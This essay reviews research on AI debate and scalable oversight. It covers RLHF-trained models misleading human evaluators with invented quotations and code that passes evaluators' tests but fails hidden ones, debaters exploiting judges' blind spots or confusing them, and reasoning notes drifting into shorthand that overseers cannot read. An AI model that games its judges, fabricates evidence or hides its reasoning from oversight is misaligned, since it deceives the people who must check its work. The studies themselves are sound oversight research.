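Arguments about a story are harder to check than a worked solution, whose steps a reader can check one by one. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model learns to make such arguments persuasive. They trained Llama 2 on QuALITY questions to choose one of two answers and argue for it. Nobody argued back, so the training resembled consultancy, except that the model chose which answer to defend.

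One version of the reward came from a model trained to predict human verdicts, using judgments collected by Khan and colleagues. Another came from a model trained on chatbot users' preferences. In a separate programming task, a program earned reward by passing the two easiest tests for its problem. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because people in their pilot study usually checked a program with only two or three simple tests.

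Thirty-five hired evaluators then judged the arguments. Unlike the judges in hidden-passage debates, they had the story, but only three minutes to use it. Ten students judged the programs, which they could run, and had ten minutes for each. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

| Training reward | Human error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
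|---|---|---|
| Arguments, predicted human verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Arguments, chatbot users' preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly improved at the tasks themselves. When the model was trained with the reward that predicted human verdicts, people judging it did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on arguments from both versions of the model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so lack of effort does not explain the result.

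The arguments became more coherent after reinforcement learning. Before, the model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, and its invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical. Afterwards it kept to one answer, and its invented evidence supported that answer. In an argument about open-access publishing, the trained model made up quotations full of economic figures, and an evaluator cited those figures as a reason to agree. The model also picked real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even an evaluator who looked them up.

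These arguments would score higher on any measure of fluency or consistency. The programs, by contrast, became harder to read. Incorrect ones had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied on running tests rather than reading the code. One trained program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's version.

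### A dispute over the training set-up

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and concluded that flaws in the training probably caused much of the effect. The software cut each story to a few hundred tokens, which left too little information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions, so on those the model could only make a guess sound good. The reward model saw none of the story. In their rerun, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

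They then switched to the newer Llama 3.1, let the model reason before answering, and gave both the writer and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. When they truncated the stories again, accuracy fell back to near chance but the hacking did not return, so the original result depended on more than the missing text.

Chandna and colleagues tested only the reward based on chatbot preferences and did not repeat the human study. The evaluators in that study did make mistakes, whatever produced the arguments they read. Wen and colleagues replied that withholding the story from the reward model is realistic, because human raters cannot read a long text for every answer. The judge in hidden-passage debate also lacks the story, but has verified quotations, and the debaters have read the story.

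The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how chatbots are normally trained, but better evidence about what can happen when a judge rewards plausible answers that it cannot check. The programming result also needs caution because the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which also encouraged the model to write dense code.

### People and models judging the same debates

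Carro and colleagues also showed their debates to 507 people. The debaters, again copies of Claude Opus 4.5, were prompted but not trained against a judge, so the study shows how people respond to a capable model's ordinary debating style. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, a limit meant to hold people's attention.

The debates covered 100 claims about ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. About half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Each person chose between two specific statements, read a debate or a consultancy, and chose again.

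Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered alone. It fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, among the 80 who had a consultant. These percentages are fairly uncertain because the groups were small. The debate group also started below 50%, so a debate that only confused people into guessing would have raised their accuracy to about 50%. The final 57.6% is too close to 50% to rule that out on its own.

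Results from a second group make guessing a less likely explanation. This group read the same kind of debate before discussing it with others, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0%. Across both groups, 61.3% of judgments after a debate were correct. People who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, so their confidence was somewhat informative.

Carro and colleagues also tried panels of judges. Three to ten minutes of discussion left accuracy almost unchanged, at 62.2%. A majority vote of separate verdicts gave 62.5%, and giving more weight to confident votes gave 65.3%. Most of the gain from voting, which they present as the most successful method, came from the debate itself. Three independent judges who are each right 61.3% of the time would produce a correct majority about 67% of the time. The real panels did worse, probably because people tended to make the same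 mistakes.

Model judges responded less consistently to the debates.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People answering alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |

Of these models, only GPT-5.2 had a statistically significant gain. The comparison with people is uneven because the models could already answer most of the questions correctly without a debate, so they had less to gain from one.

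To put the models in a position closer to the participants', Carro and colleagues instructed them to hold true or false general beliefs. Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards the beliefs it was given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with true beliefs and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with false ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, and its accuracy with false beliefs rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. A model that sticks to a false belief may be following its instructions, so these results are a poor guide to how it would weigh evidence against a belief of its own.

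Panels of models also behaved differently from panels of people. Forcing three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree cut accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. When the copies could disagree, the only judge with the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. Discussion helped only in a varied panel of seven, where accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%.

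### When a model judge is a poor substitute for a person

If people and model judges respond to different things, a debater can keep raising its score without becoming clearer or more convincing to people. The results from Carro and colleagues are consistent with such a difference but don't show which wording influenced either kind of judge.

Other comparisons have found similar results. Khan and colleagues found that people did about equally well with two debaters that model judges had rated far apart. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) found large differences in how models and people judge debate speeches. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a small Qwen model was swayed equally by strong and weak consultants. A debater trained with such a judge would have little incentive to argue better.

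A judge that closely resembles people can also fail. One of the reward models Wen and colleagues used was trained to predict human verdicts, and the arguments optimized for it misled real people more often. If a judge shares people's blind spots, training can also find arguments that exploit them. The judge that Arnesen and colleagues tuned on human verdicts could have the same weakness.

The helpful prover's solutions stayed legible, but its training had two safeguards that are missing when a frozen judge's verdict is the entire reward. The prover had to give a correct answer as well as convince the verifier to earn its reward, and the verifier kept learning from the sneaky prover's latest attempts to mislead it. The mathematics was also simple enough for a person to check in under a minute, which is rarely true of the questions that debate is meant for.

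No published study appears to have shown people a debater's speeches from before and after training against a judge, though some come close. In *R-Debater* (2025), 20 members of a university debating association compared speeches from four systems and preferred the retrieval-based one 76% of the time, but that system had not been trained on a judge's verdicts. Judging by the percentages, the result also appears to rest on only 38 choices. In *InspireDebate* (2025), three experienced debaters rated debates to check an automatic scoring system.

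The contractor experiment by Kirchner and colleagues would be easy to adapt. Researchers could give people speeches from the start, middle and end of a debate-training run, set a time limit, and record the readers' accuracy and speed. They would also need to ask the readers what each speech claimed and why.

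## What a judge constrains in a debater's language and what it leaves free

Without an experiment on human readers, the best guide to how far a debater's language can drift is which parts of its text affect the reward. A judge scores speeches, but many debaters also write private notes that the judge never reads. Sullivan and Koller, whose models are rewarded only for a correct final answer, offer a theory for text like these notes.

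### Drift as distance from human language

Sullivan and Koller define the drift of a model π as

LD(π) = average over prompts x of KL( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) )

P(· | x) is the distribution of texts that people would write in response to x, and π(· | x) is the model's own distribution. The KL divergence is the average of log(P(y | x) / π(y | x)) over texts y drawn from the human distribution. Nobody can compute P, so it is treated as a fixed but unknown distribution.

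The order of the two distributions matters a good deal. A model that writes gibberish half the time and perfectly human text the other half has a drift of at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because it still gives every human text at least half its human probability. If a model instead answers every prompt with the same fluent sentence, its drift approaches infinity because it has stopped writing everything else. Most readers would rather have the second model. The definition mainly measures lost variety, whereas the penalty in Arnesen and colleagues' preference optimization takes the distributions in the opposite order and discourages text that the reference model would hardly ever write.

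### What the theorems establish

The first theorem is that a reward for correct answers sets no upper limit on drift. The proof uses a mixture of the starting model, with weight 1/(n + 1), and a model that always writes the reasoning people would be least likely to write, followed by the right answer. As n grows, the reward never falls and the drift grows without limit.

It grows slowly, though, because the mixture gives every text at least 1/(n + 1) of its original probability and so adds at most ln(n + 1) nats. Adding 10 nats this way would require a model that writes in its original manner less than once in 22,000 replies. In the proof, a training run is any sequence of models whose reward doesn't fall, whether or not a learning algorithm would produce it. Sullivan and Koller say that this kind of reward permits drift but doesn't by itself cause it. They cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues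 suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

According to the second theorem, supervised training does have a ceiling, because the model has to keep fitting a fixed set of example texts. In the proof, the ceiling depends on the largest ratio, over all possible texts, of a text's probability among people to its probability in the training data. For texts hundreds of tokens long, that ratio could be extremely large, so the ceiling is finite but may be too high to matter.

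The third theorem shows that loosening any cap on drift allows a higher reward. Sullivan and Koller infer that developers cannot keep a model's reasoning readable without giving up performance, but the proof does not establish this. The best possible model never gives a wrong answer, while people sometimes do, and this difference alone makes its drift infinite, even if it explains itself exactly as a person would.

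A cap on drift might reduce accuracy very little. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, however they explain it, and a model copies their explanations perfectly but answers correctly 99% of the time. Its drift is 0.9·ln(0.9/0.99) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.01), or about 0.14 nats. At 99.9% accuracy the drift is 0.37 nats, so a cap at that level would leave the model a tenth of a percentage point short of perfect accuracy.

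Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the divergence in this theorem can come entirely from the answers, but they insist that it still counts as drift. They argue that on tasks people mostly fail, human reasoning leads to wrong answers, so a model that follows the same reasoning but gives right answers must mean something different by it. That is fair for a model that does follow the same reasoning. But a model could also solve the problem with a new argument in plain words, which people could follow though they would not have thought of it, and the definition counts that as drift too. DeepSeek-R1-Zero provides better evidence that making text more readable can reduce performance. The model was trained by reinforcement learning and switched between English and Chinese in its reasoning. When its developers added a penalty that made the text more readable, its performance fell.

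### Three small models on word problems

Sullivan and Koller then trained three small models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, either by reinforcement learning on the final answer or by supervised training on worked solutions, with five runs of each kind. To estimate drift, they cut off each piece of reasoning at ten points and had three small chat models predict its final answer without seeing the question. In the table, a negative legibility difference means that the reasoning was harder for these chat models to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised training.

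| Model | Accuracy before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised training | Legibility difference | Legibility difference at similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Before training, the models would answer a question and then invent new ones, so their accuracy at that stage counts a reply as right if either its first or its last answer was right. Reinforcement learning mostly taught Qwen to stop after answering, whereas Llama and Gemma had to learn how to solve the problems. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift is a side effect of learning something the model couldn't already do. One drifted Llama model confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it.

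The evidence for this is thin because it comes from three models, and only Qwen did not drift. Llama and Gemma were also still wrong most of the time, and muddled arithmetic is hard to follow in any style. The gap remained between checkpoints of similar accuracy, which partly answers that objection. The supervised models had also imitated tidy human solutions, which would make their answers easy to guess.

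In a second test, models from separate training runs tried to follow one another's reasoning. Llama and Gemma models did this less well after reinforcement learning than after supervised training, which suggests that each run drifted in its own direction. Sullivan and Koller note that none of their models became as unreadable as some much larger ones have, and that they have not yet tested the third theorem experimentally.

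### Judged speeches and private notes

Sullivan and Koller don't discuss debate, so applying their result to it is an inference. A debater writes notes and then a speech, and the total drift splits exactly into two parts:

drift of notes and speech together = drift of the speeches + average drift of the notes, given the speech

The judge's verdict depends only on the first part, so the proof of the first theorem applies to the notes almost unchanged.

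Under this definition, a judge affects the direction of drift but does not limit its distance. If a judge gave its highest score to one particular speech, a debater that learned to write only that speech would drift without limit while its reward rose. Limits on distance must come from elsewhere, such as the penalty in preference optimization or the factor of N that caps any shift under best-of-N sampling.

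Only the model that writes the notes reads them, so they can be useful to it even if nobody else can understand them. Sullivan and Koller cite a study by Jose (2025) in which reasoning models sometimes wrote illegible passages and did considerably worse when those passages were deleted. A debater's notes could turn into the same kind of shorthand. The shorthand might then spread to its speeches, since the same weights produce both, though the judge would presumably penalize it there.

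This would matter because a person could learn from the notes whether a debater believes its own case. The critics that Wells and colleagues trained on competition mathematics came to call nearly every solution wrong, and readable notes might show whether a critic had first judged the solution correct. The habits of wording that Radhakrishnan, Arnesen, Wells and Kenton and their colleagues describe all come from text the judge read, so they are not evidence about the notes.

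The truncated-reasoning test would be simple to adapt. A second model could read half of a critic's notes, without seeing the problem, and predict the objection the critic makes in its speech. It would have to predict the specific objection, because anyone can guess that the critic will object to something.

### How a judge's errors steer the wording

A judge's random mistakes add noise to the reward that averages out over many debates, but systematic mistakes keep pushing training in the same direction. *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes a similar distinction for human judges. A protocol can correct for random errors by repeating a question enough times, but it needs a separate safeguard against systematic ones.

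In 14 of the 20 experimental conditions that Elasky and colleagues studied, at least 70% of the judges' errors were acceptances of wrong solutions. In one typical set of 982 debates, the judge wrongly accepted a solution in 13.5% of debates and wrongly rejected one in 3.4%. A judge with this bias leaves the proposer room to make bad solutions look finished. Errors were split about evenly for the weakest pairing of models, and the judge in Wells and colleagues' runs ended up rejecting too much, which rewarded the critic for stock complaints. The same kind of training can therefore produce soothing or abusive prose, depending on which way the judge errs.

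An opponent may do little to prevent errors that arise when a dishonest speaker plays to a judge's false intuition. Michael and colleagues classified their human judges' mistakes and found that this had happened in 29% of the mistakes in debate and 24% of those in consultancy. Given the judges' overall error rates, that is about 5% of all debates and 6% of all consultancies.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warned that a debater might exploit a "bug" in the human judge, or use bribes and threats, which work as long as the judge believes them. It also pointed out that a losing player may complicate the debate to make the outcome less predictable. Random error in judging is therefore not necessarily harmless. A debater that would win 20% of clear debates can raise its chances to 50% by making them so confusing that the judge decides at random, and it has most to gain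 when it is defending a false answer. The trained debaters described so far mostly became more emphatic rather than more obscure, but their judges may not have been confused by obscurity in the way a tired person is.

In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk on overseeing capable systems, Voudouris describes the general problem that debaters can steer an argument towards a judge's cognitive blind spots. His 2026 paper with Witte and Akata examines judge hacking in debates that break a question into smaller ones. According to Carro and colleagues, its main result is that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win. Training people to judge may not remove such errors, since *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) cites findings that even trained judges are prone to anchoring, hindsight bias and statistical mistakes.

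### Juries and the errors they share

As a partial remedy, Voudouris proposes replacing the single judge with a jury. He adds that juries help when the jurors' errors are fairly uncorrelated, but can make matters worse when the jurors share a bias.

If a misleading phrase fools each of seven jurors 30% of the time, independently, it fools a majority only 13% of the time. If it fools each of them 60% of the time, it fools a majority 71% of the time. Voting strengthens whichever tendency most jurors have, and training favors the phrases that fool most of them.

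Model jurors also make many of the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, expresses the variance of a panel's error as

(1/K)·ε(1 − ε)·[1 + (K − 1)ρ]

where K is the number of jurors, ε is each one's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, seven jurors reduce the variance to 57% of a single juror's, and no number of jurors can reduce it below half. In practice the best three-model jury scored 89.61%, just 0.06 points above the best single judge. Letting the jurors argue with each other was no better. No discussion beat its strongest member, because a confident wrong verdict could talk another juror out of a right one.

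How the jury combines its scores also matters. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky prove in *RoPoLL* that ordinary polling can be biased without limit if even one juror is corrupted. If the panel averaged scores with no upper limit, such as the logit differences Radhakrishnan used as a reward, a debater could win by exploiting one juror's weakness. A majority of yes-or-no votes doesn't have this flaw.

Carro and colleagues found that voting helped human juries somewhat, but that enlarging model juries from three to seven made no significant difference. They also caution that their debaters argued assigned statements, so the experiment did not search for claims or phrasings that a jury would get wrong. Voudouris and his co-authors regard that worst case as the crucial one. Zhou's result is closer to it and less encouraging, since training against a panel of three judges raised the panel's error rate.

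### Drift from conversation alone

A debater's language can also change without any reward. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had seven models argue about 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with no judge and no training. In self-play, each model's replies started out similar to the other models' and then moved towards a style of its own. This also happened when the models had neutral roles instead of opposing sides. Selected debates ended similarly when repeated with three random seeds.

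Ko and Geiping call these end points attractors. When they paired different models, some influenced their partners more than others. Partners of Claude Haiku took on its traits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily swayed. They also cite Anthropic's observation that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 were left to talk, over 90% of their conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols with a tiny vocabulary.

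One of their statistics is weaker than it looks. They turn each final reply into a list of 384 numbers, then divide the average squared distance to the nearest other model's replies by the spread of the model's own replies. They take a score above 1 as evidence of separation, and every model scores above 1. But the average squared distance between two groups always equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centres. The score is therefore above 1 even if the centres coincide, and two identical groups would score 2. Four of the eight published scores are below 2. The evidence for separate attractors has to come from the plotted paths, the repeated seeds and the effects of pairing.

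Debate studies could control for this by having the untrained model debate itself for the same number of turns. Comparing early and late turns within those debates would show the effect of conversation, and comparing the same turn before and after training would show the effect of training. Repeating the training would add evidence, because Sullivan and Koller's runs drifted in different directions, while a fixed judge should push every run in roughly the same one. These are inferences from the two studies, and nobody has tested them on debaters.

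| Likely source of a habit | Before training | In repeated training runs | With a different judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation between copies | Present, and stronger in later turns | Recurs | Stays |
| The judge's systematic errors | Rare | Recurs | Changes |
| Freedom in text that no reward depends on | Rare | Varies | Varies |

The last column can mislead if the second judge shares the first one's weakness.

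The control is hardly necessary for some of the habits already described. Claude 2's debater wrote each argument without reading the other, so its "at first glance" opening cannot have come from conversation. Nor can the invented verdicts in the single-player Gemini run, which appeared in the model's only turn and went from rare to almost universal during training. The cause of the repetition in the second speeches of Arnesen and colleagues' debaters is harder to identify. The supervised model already repeated itself before any reward was involved, but at that stage each copy was also already reading the other's prose.
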